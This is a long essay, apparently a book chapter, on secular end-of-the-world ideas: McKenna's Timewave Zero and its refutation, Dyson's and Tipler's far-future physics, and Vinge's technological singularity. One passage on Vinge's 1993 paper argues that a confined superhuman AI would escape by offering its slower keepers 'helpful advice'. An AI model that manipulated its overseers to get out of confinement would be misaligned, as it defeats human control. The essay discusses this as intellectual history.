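The *I Ching* is an ancient Chinese book of divination with sixty-four hexagrams, which are figures of six lines, each broken or unbroken. Their traditional order, called the King Wen sequence, looks irregular. McKenna built his wave from that order in five steps.

1. He counted how many lines change from each hexagram to the next. The first hexagram has six unbroken lines and the second has six broken ones, so the first number is 6, and the list goes on 2, 4, 4, 4, 3. Going from the last hexagram back to the first completes a list of sixty-four numbers.
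2. He drew the numbers as a graph and laid over it a copy turned upside down, so that one line runs forwards and the other backwards.
3. A hexagram consists of six lines, or two groups of three, or one whole. He therefore set six of these double graphs side by side, put two copies three times as large over them, and put one copy six times as large over everything. The result is 6 × 64 = 384 units long, and he let each unit stand for a day.
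4. At each of the 384 points he compared the forward and backward lines, in distance and in slope, gave the three sizes weights of 1, 3 and 6, and combined the results into one number.
5. He added together copies of this pattern, each stretched to sixty-four times the scale of the last. In 1986 his programmer, Peter Meyer, added ever smaller copies too, which made the wave a fractal, a shape that repeats at every scale.

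A fall in the finished wave represents increasing novelty, and a rise represents increasing habit. The wave reaches zero only at the end. In the fractal version, the shape of the last 4,306 years repeats in the last 67 years, then in the last 384 days, the last 6 days, the last 2¼ hours, and so on. Infinitely many repetitions fit in before the end, just as a quantity growing hyperbolically doubles infinitely many times in a finite period. The formula's value never becomes infinite, but McKenna chose to interpret zero as infinite novelty.

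McKenna argued in *Derivation of the Timewave from the King Wen Sequence of Hexagrams* that the old Chinese order must be deliberate, partly because the number of lines that change from one hexagram to the next is even exactly three times as often as it is odd. This ratio is less remarkable than it sounds, because the hexagrams come in pairs and the number of changes within a pair is always even. The ratio therefore only requires half of the other thirty-two steps to be odd, which happens more than a quarter of the time when the pairs are shuffled at random. McKenna's other two properties make the combination much rarer, and he counted only four cases in over 27,000 random sequences. However, he had picked the properties after looking at the sequence, and even a deliberate order would not make the sequence a record of history.

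### Fitting the date

Nothing in the wave determines when it reaches zero. Von Foerster and his students derived their doomsday date from population estimates, but McKenna had no measurements of novelty, so he slid the graph along world history until its falls seemed to match the periods he considered novel.

The 1975 edition of *The Invisible Landscape*, which Terence McKenna wrote with his brother, starts the last 67-year cycle in 1945, with the atomic bomb, and ends it "around the year 2012" (quoted in Meyer, *Terence McKenna's Timewave Zero Theory*). In *The Zero Date Reconsidered*, Meyer (2014) reconstructs how McKenna arrived at an exact date. Sixty-four periods of 384 days make 24,576 days, which, counted from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, end on 18 November 2012. A Maya calendar cycle of about 5,125 years was due to end that December, close to the winter solstice, and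 McKenna moved his date to 22 December and then, around 1990, to the 21st.

The choice of Hiroshima is arbitrary. Meyer suggests that the assassination of President Kennedy could be used instead, and the same sum would then give 6 March 2031. More seriously, he found that the point 24,576 days before the end is the start of a rise into habit on the original wave, not a burst of novelty. Moving the end by thirty-three days then put Hiroshima in a stretch where little happens, so the event McKenna had used to find the date was no longer an example of what the wave was supposed to show.

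### Watkins's objection

Matthew Watkins, a British mathematician who had just finished his doctorate, admired McKenna and offered to help with the mathematics. He condensed the procedure for the 384 numbers into a single formula and, in the process, found a step missing from the description in *The Invisible Landscape*. This step reverses the sign of half of the slope differences. In the software manual, Meyer called it the "half twist" and wrote that the reason for it was "not well understood at present". Watkins recounts in *Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination?* that he met McKenna at the Maya ruins of Palenque in 1996 and told him to justify the step or give up the theory.

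McKenna could not remember why the half twist was there. He then suggested that it preserved a geometric property of the overlaid graphs, but Watkins showed that it does the reverse. With the half twist, the sign of a slope difference can depend on its position in the row of 384, so two places where the lines have the same shape can get different numbers. Removing the half twist changes the wave, and McKenna agreed that the changed wave did not fit history as he saw it. The apparent fit, which was the main reason for believing in the wave, therefore depended on a step that nobody could explain.

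Watkins also objected that the wave's basic unit is one day on earth, yet McKenna applied the wave to billions of years before the earth existed.

McKenna conceded at Palenque that the theory had "no basis in rational thought", and himself proposed the title "Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination", but he did not abandon the theory. Watkins's *2012 and the "Watkins Objection" to Terence McKenna's "Timewave Theory"* (2010) describes how a physicist, John Sheliak, produced a revised wave without the half twist, which McKenna presented as an improvement. By 1998 the software offered four sets of 384 numbers. In *The Watkins Objection is Not Fatal*, Meyer replied that people should separate the mathematics from McKenna's use of it. That is fair, but Watkins had already granted that the wave was a well-defined function while denying that it measured anything.

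When Watkins challenged him again, McKenna said the theory was worth spreading even if it was false, because people who expected a transformation in 2012 would act in ways that made one more likely. Von Foerster, by contrast, had named a date so that people would prevent what he predicted. McKenna also pointed out that the wave showed a great surge of novelty at about the time of his meeting with Watkins, so perhaps it had predicted its own refutation. St John thinks the theory may have been partly an elaborate joke.

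By the time McKenna died in April 2000, the date had spread beyond his own work. The World (2016) quotes a British academic, Andrew Wilson, who traced the popular prophecy to McKenna's 1975 book. That account is slightly too simple, because the archaeologist Michael Coe had suggested in 1966 that the Maya expected the world to end with the cycle. Later scholars mostly rejected Coe's reading.

Nothing unusual happened on 21 December 2012. Like some of William Miller's followers, Meyer then looked for another date. He noticed that one of the wave's steepest falls begins 6,144 days before the end, matched the start of that fall to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and got a new end date of 8 July 2018. When that day also passed, he admitted that there was no evidence for any particular date, and that without one the theory could neither explain nor predict anything.

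### An Eschaton that is not a god

The word also appeared in physics, in the title of a 1989 paper by Frank Tipler. The British novelist Charles Stross made it a proper name in *Singularity Sky* (2003), where the Eschaton is an artificial superintelligence that emerges in the twenty-first century, so fast that nobody notices until it acts. It instantly removes nine-tenths of humanity from the earth and, according to a review in Strange Horizons, scatters them over thousands of light years and thousands of years into the past. People later find them living on habitable planets, each with a monument carrying the same message, which begins "I am the Eschaton. I am not your god."

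The Eschaton goes on to say that it is descended from human beings and exists in their future. It then gives one commandment, in the English of the King James Bible: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone." This forbids anyone to use time travel to change the Eschaton's past, which might prevent it from ever existing. The rule is therefore self-defence rather than morality, and it does not cover how people treat one another.

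Stross kept the outward signs of a last day, including a sudden disappearance that resembles Paul's account of the living going up into the clouds. But nobody in the novel is taken as a reward or a punishment, the dead stay dead, and the Eschaton has no plan to perfect anyone. As in Dodd's theology, the decisive event is already over and people have to live after it, so the Eschaton is not the last thing. The plot follows the New Republic, a repressive state that blunders into a war as though the Eschaton had never come.

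## Computation at the end of the universe, 1979–1998

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, proposed raising the dead by science over a century before Stross's novel, in which the dead stay dead. He thought people should give up war and unite in the single task of bringing back everyone who had ever died. Each generation would collect the scattered particles of its parents' bodies and put them together again, and the growing population would settle other planets. Fedorov, a devout Orthodox Christian, read the prophecies of judgement as a threat that people could avert by doing this work, which puts him closer to the older prophets than to the apocalyptic writers.

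Fedorov's followers published his papers after he died, and the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, as a young man, had known him. The Western physicists who later took up the same questions seem to have done so without his influence. In *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to the literature, Ćirković names the British scientists J. D. Bernal and J. B. S. Haldane as the inspiration for Freeman Dyson and others. The American physicist Frank Tipler also traces his line of research to Bernal, and his main paper on resurrection, *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (Tipler, 1989), does not cite Fedorov.

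### Dyson's slow thinkers

Physical eschatology is the scientific study of the far future of the universe and of life in it. The British astronomer Martin Rees used the word "eschatology" in an astrophysics title in 1969, and Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin named the field in 1997. Rees studied a closed universe, in which gravity eventually stops the expansion and pulls everything back together in a "big crunch". According to Prospect's *The science of eternity*, radiation from the approaching stars in such a collapse would make the sky hotter than the stars' interiors.

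Dyson, a physicist at Princeton, preferred an open universe, which expands and cools forever. In *Time Without End* (1979), he hoped to make eschatology a respectable science and "not merely a branch of theology". He was replying to the physicist Steven Weinberg, who had written that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more it also seems pointless. Dyson wanted to know whether life could keep having new experiences forever with a limited supply of energy.

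Dyson began by asking whether consciousness depends on the matter in a brain or only on how that matter is arranged. If it needs flesh and blood, it also needs warmth, and it will end when the fuel runs out. Dyson assumed that only the arrangement matters, so life could move into other materials, perhaps a cloud of electrically charged dust. He also assumed that a copy of a creature, running at half the original's temperature, would have the same thoughts at half the speed.

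Each thought gives off a minimum amount of heat, which is proportional to the temperature *T*. Since the number of thoughts per second is also proportional to *T*, the power a creature uses is

power = constant × *Q* × *T*²

where *Q* is its complexity, the number of bits it processes in one moment of consciousness. Dyson put *Q* at about 10²³ for a person and 10³³ for the human species. A society that halves its temperature thinks half as fast but uses a quarter of the power, so each thought costs half as much.

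Cooling down is not enough, because the creature must also get rid of its waste heat. As the temperature drops, the maximum rate at which a body with a given number of electrons can radiate heat falls as *T*³, while the rate at which the creature produces heat falls only as *T*². Below a certain temperature, it would therefore overheat. Dyson proposed that the creature hibernate, stopping thought for long periods while its radiator continues to lose heat.

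In his example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall as *t*^(−3/8), where *t* is the age of the universe. The amount of thinking per year then falls as

*t*^(−3/8) × *t*^(−3/8) = *t*^(−3/4)

and the energy used per year as

*t*^(−3/8) × *t*^(−6/8) = *t*^(−9/8)

The first quantity shrinks more slowly than 1/*t*, so its total over all future time grows without limit, as *t*^(1/4). The second shrinks faster than 1/*t*, so its total is finite. When the universe is a hundred million times its present age, this society would live at 0.3 degrees above absolute zero and be awake for a thousandth of the time. A society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about the energy the sun radiates in eight hours.

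Dyson also wanted his immortals to remember where they came from. A digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms fills up, so he proposed analogue storage, such as the angle between two stars, which they could measure more and more precisely as the universe expanded. The capacity would grow only as the logarithm of time, so immortals could keep learning, but very slowly.

### The broken alarm clock

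In 1998 two teams of astronomers found from the brightness of distant exploding stars that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that does not thin out as space grows. Krauss and Starkman showed in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that Dyson's plan would fail in a universe with a cosmological constant, because his sleepers need temperatures that fall forever. Such a universe has a faint background radiation whose temperature never falls, and anything colder must use energy to stay cold. The sleepers would also lose sight of every galaxy outside the local supercluster in a little over two trillion years.

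Krauss and Starkman thought hibernation would fail in any universe that expands forever. Hibernating beings would need an alarm clock, which would use energy and give off heat. A clock made of a finite number of particles would also eventually break while nobody was awake to repair it. Slow, reversible computation can in principle use almost no energy, but a finite memory fills up, and erasing it produces heat. Without erasure, the beings could only rearrange the same data, which Krauss and Starkman did not consider life.

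Dyson answered that the original argument could still hold if life used analogue rather than digital computers. But he accepted that it fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013). The dispute is over whether life can last forever, since Krauss and Starkman still allowed that it could last more than 10⁵⁰ years.

### Infinite time before the crunch

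Tipler chose the closed universe, which Dyson had said made him feel claustrophobic. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), Tipler and the British cosmologist John Barrow proposed a "final anthropic principle", which holds that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out. The science writer Martin Gardner mocked it as the "completely ridiculous anthropic principle", or CRAP.

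Tipler defines life as information processing and a person as a program that could pass for human in conversation. For life to last forever in his sense, processing must continue somewhere until the end of time, the total amount of processing must be infinite, and stored information must be able to grow without limit. He added the third condition because a finite memory would eventually repeat itself, and he found endless repetition morally repugnant.

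A closed universe lasts for a finite time by the clock, but Tipler measured a life by the number of thoughts in it. Suppose that one second remains before the crunch and that a computer performs each step ten times as fast as the one before:

0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + 0.0009 + ... = 0.999... = 1 second

The computer completes infinitely many steps before the second is over. For anyone living inside it, no step would be the last.

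Infinitely many steps would still require infinite energy, because the collapsing universe gets hotter and storing each bit takes more energy at a higher temperature. If the temperature rises tenfold with each step, the energy required grows as 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 and so on, which has no finite total. Dyson had considered a universe that collapses evenly and concluded that life could never "squeeze an infinite subjective time into a finite universe". Tipler pointed out that most closed universes shrink at different speeds in different directions, so radiation becomes hotter along one axis than another. An engine can run on a difference in temperature, as a steam engine does, and Tipler calculated that this difference grows fast enough to supply the energy for infinitely many steps.

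Another problem is that known physics may not apply to all the steps. In the example above, less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds remains after the forty-fourth step, with infinitely many steps still to come. That is about the Planck time, and physicists have no accepted theory of space and time at shorter intervals. Tipler acknowledged in a note that in the physicist John Wheeler's rival theory, evolution stops at the Planck time and the infinities disappear.

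The parts of this computer also have to communicate. In most collapsing universes, regions lose contact before the end because light no longer has time to cross between them. In a rare kind, every region stays in contact with every other, and all their histories end at a single point, which Tipler called the Omega Point after Teilhard's centre of converging minds. To reach it, life has to spread through the whole universe and steer the collapse. Tipler argued in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that life could do this because chaotic motion magnifies small pushes into large effects. Ray Kurzweil later imagined intelligence waking up the universe without a collapse.

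### Why Tipler called it the eschaton

The Lutheran theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg had asked scientists whether the Christian belief in an imminent end that already affects the present could fit a universe with billions of years to go. In a 1989 paper, Tipler replied that the physical end of time was the eschaton. His Omega Point is strictly the last thing, since nothing comes after it. It is also a telos, because life has by then learned everything there is to know.

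Tipler found the attributes of God in the Omega Point. In his account, as the end approaches, life becomes omnipresent by filling the universe, omnipotent by controlling all matter and energy, and omniscient as its stored information becomes infinite. He called the Omega Point transcendent because it lies on the boundary of space and time, and immanent because every history leads into it. He proposed that the requirement that histories end there might determine the laws of physics, but admitted that he could not prove that any solution of the equations met this requirement.

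Tipler expected a closed universe to last at least another hundred billion years, though the dead would not notice the wait. Light from every past event would reach the Omega Point, and life shortly before it could use that information to simulate everyone who had ever lived, perhaps starting from their last memories. Ordinary bodies could not survive the heat by then. Tipler quoted Paul's contrast between the natural body and the spiritual body that rises, and took the spiritual body to be a simulated one, improved and unable to die.

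If the light had lost too many details, a cruder method was to simulate every possible person, including all the real ones. Tipler estimated that human DNA can code for about 10^(10⁶) possible people, and that each of their brains could hold any of about 2^(10¹⁵) sets of memories. These numbers are enormous but finite, so a computer whose power grows without limit could eventually simulate every combination.

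The philosopher David Hume had objected that general immortality would have to include a porter who is drunk on gin by ten in the morning. Tipler was happy to include him. He expected the resurrected to live in whatever world they liked, or to grow towards perfection with their hosts' help. He called this grace because nobody could earn or buy it. He expected it partly on economic grounds, since caring for all of humanity would take a tiny share of the available computing power.

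Tipler still called himself an atheist in 1989 because he had no experimental evidence for the theory. He took it seriously, he said, because a visit to a Nazi death camp had convinced him that nothing is uglier than extermination, and physicists know that a beautiful postulate is more likely to be true than an ugly one. He dedicated the 1994 book to his wife's grandparents, three of whom the Nazis had killed. His reason is moving but weak because, like Teilhard, he inferred what the universe is like from what people could bear.

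### Moravec's simulated earth

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had described a less demanding form of resurrection in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to match human intelligence within about fifty years and then to replace people, as children replace their parents, and he was cheerful about this. People who wanted to keep up could transfer their minds to machines. He imagined a robot surgeon copying a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time and replacing each layer with a simulation.

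Moravec estimated that a human mind needed about ten trillion calculations a second, and that a thousand-dollar computer would reach that speed by 2030. Graphics cards costing less than a thousand dollars reached it in about 2017, by a simple count of operations.

Moravec then suggested that the dead might be recovered almost completely by much cleverer historians with much better instruments, just as historians already reconstruct people in part from letters and bones. He also imagined a computer made of matter as dense as a neutron star, which would simulate the entire surface of the earth atom by atom. It would run history forwards and backwards, trying different random choices until the results matched the surviving evidence, and it would bring everyone in that history to life.

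This needs only a very large computer, not an infinite one, and does not depend on how the universe ends. Its weakness is that many different pasts could have left the same evidence. A medieval peasant who left no trace could have had any of countless personalities, and the simulator could not tell which was right.

### What Pannenberg accepted

Pannenberg, who taught in Munich, defended Tipler more warmly than most physicists did. In his reply to the 1989 paper, he welcomed a "remarkable convergence" with Christian teaching. He thought a simulation could preserve a person's identity, provided it also allowed God to transform that person. In *Breaking a Taboo* (1995), he added that theologians should be ashamed when an atheist physicist saw more in the promise of resurrection than they did.

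Pannenberg's main complaint was that Tipler's theory had no place for Christ. Pannenberg, like Dodd, believed that the decisive event had already happened. Jesus had risen, shared in God's rule over the universe, and would bring others to life at the end, so Christians did not need computers to take over the cosmos first. Tipler had written that he was not a Christian because he did not think the historical evidence for Jesus's resurrection was good enough. Pannenberg found this odd because historians usually doubt the resurrection on the grounds that the dead cannot rise, while Tipler, a physicist, said they could.

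Pannenberg also rejected Tipler's argument that logic alone requires the universe to exist. Tipler thought a great many other universes must exist too, because he accepted the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible history really happens. Pannenberg believed that God had freely chosen to create one world and could have created none. He also objected that Tipler gave no serious treatment of sin. In Pannenberg's account of the resurrection, judgement burns away whatever cannot survive in God's presence, whereas Tipler thought the errors of the dead might simply be deleted.

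Tipler had claimed in the preface to his book that theology was a branch of physics. In *Modern Cosmology*, a lecture at a conference on the book in Innsbruck, Pannenberg (1997) preferred to say that physics was approaching theology. The difference matters because a Christian who accepted Tipler's version would have to give up belief in the resurrection if the universe turned out not to collapse.

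### Checking the predictions

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, gave Tipler his best scientific support in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). Deutsch believed that the laws of physics allow a computer that can simulate any physically possible environment. In its strongest form, this principle needs unlimited memory and running time, which an Omega Point universe would supply. But he rejected Tipler's theology, arguing that the inhabitants would never be omniscient because at every moment before the end they would know only a finite amount and still have problems to solve. By 2011 he thought observations had refuted the Omega Point theory.

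The South African cosmologist George Ellis, reviewing Tipler's book in *Nature* in 1994, called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". That is unfair in one respect, because Tipler had made predictions that could be proved wrong. *The Physics of Immortality*, a 1990s mailing list post on diyhpl.us, records several of them. The measured values below are modern and rounded.

| Quantity | Tipler's prediction | Measured |
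|---|---|---|
| Mass of the top quark | 185 ± 20 GeV | about 173 GeV |
| Mass of the Higgs boson | 220 ± 20 GeV | about 125 GeV |
| Hubble constant (speed of expansion), km/s per megaparsec | 45 or less | about 67 to 73 |
| Unevenness of the cosmic background radiation | below 6 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁵ |

Tipler's prediction of the top quark's mass succeeded, though indirect measurements had already narrowed the range before anyone detected the particle. His prediction for the Higgs boson clearly failed, missing the measured mass by nearly five times his stated margin of error. The Big Questions' *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* (2011) treated the first signs of the particle as evidence against Tipler's God. Nielsen's *PREdicted the Higgs Mass* (2012) compared the measured mass of 126 ± 1 GeV (a unit of energy also used for mass) with the 129.4 ± 2 GeV predicted by his own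 theory, which came much closer without an Omega Point.

Tipler has since withdrawn the assumption behind his Higgs figure. He later argued, in an interview with the science journalist Horgan in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science*, that the theory follows from the known laws of physics. He reasoned that black holes evaporate and that complete evaporation would destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids, so the universe must collapse before it happens. Most specialists now think that the information escapes as the black hole evaporates, in which case the universe does not have to collapse to preserve it.

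### Could the universe still collapse?

The accelerating expansion was an even bigger problem for Tipler's theory than for Dyson's, because Tipler's first prediction was that the universe must be closed and eventually collapse. If the cosmological constant is really constant, the universe will never collapse. Tipler replied that future life could stop the acceleration by destroying ordinary matter on a huge scale, but nobody else has found much reason to expect this.

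The acceleration might also stop by itself. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) explains that the fate of life depends on whether dark energy, the general name for whatever causes the acceleration, changes over time. Most of the possibilities are "dead ends for life".

In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies with a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. The evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova measurements the team included, which is below the five that physicists usually require to claim a discovery. In January 2026 the Dark Energy Survey, which used a telescope in Chile, found that a changing dark energy fitted its data no better than a constant one. Together, the results give only slight reason to doubt that dark energy is constant.

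In a universe as flat as this one appears to be, the expansion stops only if the density of dark energy eventually becomes negative, so a weakening of dark energy would not be enough to cause a collapse. In 2025, the physicists Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye published a model in which the density does become negative and the universe ends in a big crunch in about twenty billion years. It is one of many models that fit the data.

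Even that crunch might not be enough for Tipler's theory. It would have to be the rare kind in which all regions stay in contact, and life would have to fill the universe in a fifth of the time he had allowed.

### Would the copy be the same person?

Dyson had asked whether a copy of his brain would *think* it was him, which is easier to answer than whether it would *be* him. A perfect copy would remember his childhood and answer to his name, even if Dyson were still alive in the next room. Few people would then say that the copy was him too.

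The British philosopher Antony Flew had objected on these grounds to any resurrection by replica. He wrote that punishing or rewarding a copy for what the dead man did would be as unfair as punishing one identical twin for the other's acts. Tipler answered that twins have different memories, whereas the original and the copy would be the same in every respect. He also appealed to copyright law, under which someone who copies a word-processing program without paying cannot argue in defense that the copy is only a replica.

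Tipler's copyright example weakens his case. A court treats two copies as the same *work*, but they are still separate copies, and deleting one doesn't affect the other. Tipler also suggested that the Omega Point could run several simulations of one person at once and let them develop differently. If each simulation is the person who died, they are all the same person, which can't be right once one has chosen perfection and another a garden of sensual pleasures.

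Moravec answered that a person is a pattern and that the matter carrying it is unimportant. Living bodies give this view some support, since they constantly replace their atoms. Pannenberg made the same point and credited Thomas Aquinas with the idea that identity lies in a kind of programme contained in the soul. Aquinas had also discussed whether God could resurrect a cannibal, all of whose atoms belonged to other people. Tipler recalls that an audience of theologians laughed at this example in 1990. He was right not to laugh, because the example is a real difficulty for Fedorov, who wanted the original particles back, though it disappears if only the pattern is needed.

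But the computer would have to get the pattern from somewhere. If it read the pattern from light that had left the person during life, the simulation would at least be causally linked to that person, as a photograph is to a face. The brute-force method provides no such link. It would produce Hume's porter along with an immense number of people almost identical to him, each with slightly different memories and equally sure of being the original, and nothing in the computer would indicate which of them had lived. Tipler replied that every possible person lives in one of the many worlds, so each simulation revives somebody. Pannenberg, who had accepted resurrection by simulation, did not believe in those worlds, and he did not need them because in his version God remembers who the dead were.

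## Vernor Vinge and the first singularity writers, 1983–2000

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, thought the human era would probably end by about 2030, while Tipler expected the universe to last at least another hundred billion years. Vinge made "singularity" the usual name for the end of the human era, and some of his first readers were soon arguing about whether the idea was a forecast or a religion.

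Vinge came to the idea of the singularity through a problem in writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee that becomes highly intelligent when linked to a computer. When he tried to sell a story about a human with the same advantage, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the words "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can describe what a much more intelligent character does, but has to invent that character's thoughts with an ordinary mind.

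### The column and the novel

In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge says he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He published the idea in January 1983 in a short column for *Omni* magazine. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this already troubled science-fiction writers, because to set a story more than a century ahead, they needed an intervening nuclear war to hold back progress and keep the world simple enough to describe.

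The black hole in the column stands for a limit on prediction. The world continues past that limit, but novelists can no longer write about it.

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids Campbell's objection by leaving out the superhuman beings. Its characters have spent long periods inside "bobbles", spheres in which time stands still. About three hundred of them emerge some fifty million years from now to an earth with no other people. Everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century, and the survivors disagree about why. One blames alien invaders, and another thinks humanity destroyed itself. Jason Mudge, a millenarian Christian whom the others treat as a bore, believes that Christ returned and that he missed it. Tunç Blumenthal, who entered his bobble later than nearly anyone else, remembers such rapid progress and such close links between minds that he suspects people turned into something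 else and left.

Vinge favours Blumenthal's explanation but never confirms it. An empty planet is consistent with all four theories, so the survivors cannot tell an extinction from a departure. Mudge and Blumenthal agree on most of the events, since in both accounts the living disappear within a short time and anyone who was away is left behind. But in Mudge's account Christ chooses whom to take, while in Blumenthal's the people in the bobbles missed the event by accident.

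### The 1993 paper

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made the argument as non-fiction at a NASA symposium. He gave four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhuman.
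- Biologists may find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge treated the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence that it would arrive, because any one of them would be enough. But he also wrote that the first three depend largely on improvements in computer hardware, so all three could fail if hardware stopped improving.

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years, so Vinge also gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. That window is still open in 2026. His forecast depends on when hardware matches the human brain, and experts at a 1992 workshop disagreed widely about when that would be. Most accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already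 within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another suspected that they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing a gap of a thousand takes about 20 years and a gap of ten billion about 66.

Vinge was unusually clear about what would count against his forecast. He thought that in the worst case humanity might never reach the threshold. Engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex machines, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, but progress would end.

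Good had argued that intelligent machines would design better ones, and Vinge added a reason to expect this to happen very quickly. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die with it. People can test an idea in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. Vinge called this "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

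Vinge also thought nobody could prevent the singularity. He argued that all advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned them would only ensure that "someone else will get them first". Governments have restrained some technologies, such as human cloning, but those offered much smaller rewards.

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), had proposed keeping superhuman machines safe by confining them or giving them rules. Vinge rejected both methods. To show why confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and eventually the prisoner would think of some "helpful advice" that led to escape. If the masters ignored all advice,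 they would have no use for the prisoner. Vinge also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer more dangerous machines.

The prisoner in this example is only what Vinge called weakly superhuman, a human mind that runs fast. He doubted that speed alone would achieve much, since a thousand years of a dog's thoughts would probably not add up to one human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to differ from ours in kind, but admitted he could hardly say how.

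### Spare parts and gods

Vinge thought the post-human era could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, but he could imagine worse. Thinking of the way people use animals, he suggested that superhuman minds might want components of roughly human intelligence. Some of these might resemble people so devoted to a single task that we would put them in a mental hospital.

Vinge recalled Good's rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He loved the rule but found it hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it. If people could follow it, he thought, that might be some evidence that such kindness is possible in this universe. This is the closest the paper comes to a last judgement, though no one in it keeps a record of what people deserve.

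Vinge looked for a safer route to the singularity in what he called intelligence amplification, which would improve people instead of replacing them. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, brain implants for stroke patients, and using the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He was disappointed that these ideas did not seem clearly safer. One reader warned that amplified individuals would form a "rather sinister elite", and Vinge noted that people evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, whereas a machine built from scratch might be kinder.

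Even the best outcome troubled Vinge. He thought people might become immortal, but a mind that never grew would begin to repeat itself after a few thousand years. Tipler had required unlimited memory for the same reason. A mind that did grow would eventually have little in common with the person it had been. Minds might also copy themselves, merge and divide. Vinge thought human ideas of good and evil depend on minds being separate and unchanging, so they might not apply in the new era. He expected the boundaries between people to dissolve, whereas Teilhard had promised that people would become more distinct as they united. Vinge could not decide whether to welcome or fear this change.

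"The Coming Technological Singularity" closes with Freeman Dyson's line that God is "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". Vinge says Dyson is right, and he seems to mean it. But this God resembles the Christian one only in being beyond human understanding. It did not create the world and has made no promises to anyone. Vinge is more playful about gods elsewhere in the paper, where he imagines a world of benevolent machines, each a thousand times as capable as its owner, and adds that one of his wishes might be to become one of them.

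### Three claims under one name

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea, and 13 did, as he records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In their replies, *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Brin, Broderick, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), people used "the Singularity" for three different claims: that there is a time past which nobody can predict anything, that Good's intelligence explosion will happen, and that technical progress will keep getting faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that Vinge seemed to believe several such claims without saying which one defined the word.

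Vinge described the Singularity as a limit on prediction, which would end only forecasting. He stated the limit most strongly in a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved by Elon University, where he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". The physicist Michael Nielsen replied that a useful prediction needs only some futures to be likelier than others, and that physics already rules out many, such as any in which messages travel faster than light. Bostrom thought that if nothing at all could be known, people would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish, arguing that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think in abstractions, as people can. He expected prediction to get gradually harder the further ahead people look, as it always has, with no point at which it suddenly becomes impossible.

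The limit also moves. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002) discusses a horizon of this kind. Faster progress may reduce how many years ahead people can see, but the horizon moves forward with them. Nobody reaches it, so it cannot be an eschaton.

An intelligence explosion would end human control of events and perhaps the species. Hanson identified the assumption behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer takes one year to become 1 percent smarter and that the task never gets harder. The next 1 percent then takes 1/1.01 of a year, and so on:

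1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + 1/1.01³ + ... = 101 years

The engineer's intelligence becomes infinite after 101 years. But if every step is also 1 percent harder than the one before, each takes exactly a year, and intelligence grows exponentially without ever becoming infinite. If every step is 2 percent harder, the engineer gains about the same small amount each year.

Hanson thought tasks usually get harder because people make the easy improvements first. Average intelligence test scores had risen at a steady rate through the twentieth century, and computers had made chip designers more capable without speeding up the improvement of chips. Max More, a British philosopher, added that a superhuman mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. These are good reasons to doubt that everything would change within days, but weaker reasons to doubt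 a change over ten or twenty years.

Steady acceleration does not end anything on a particular day. Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which people would gain much longer lives first and much greater intelligence later, with some well ahead of others. This is close to the postmillennial hope that human work will gradually bring about a good age. An intelligence explosion would be as sudden as the premillennial return of Christ, but no rescuer would come from outside. Progress might also slow down, and the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg listed the moment when it begins to slow as one possible meaning of "singularity".

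### The Extropians and the meaning of life

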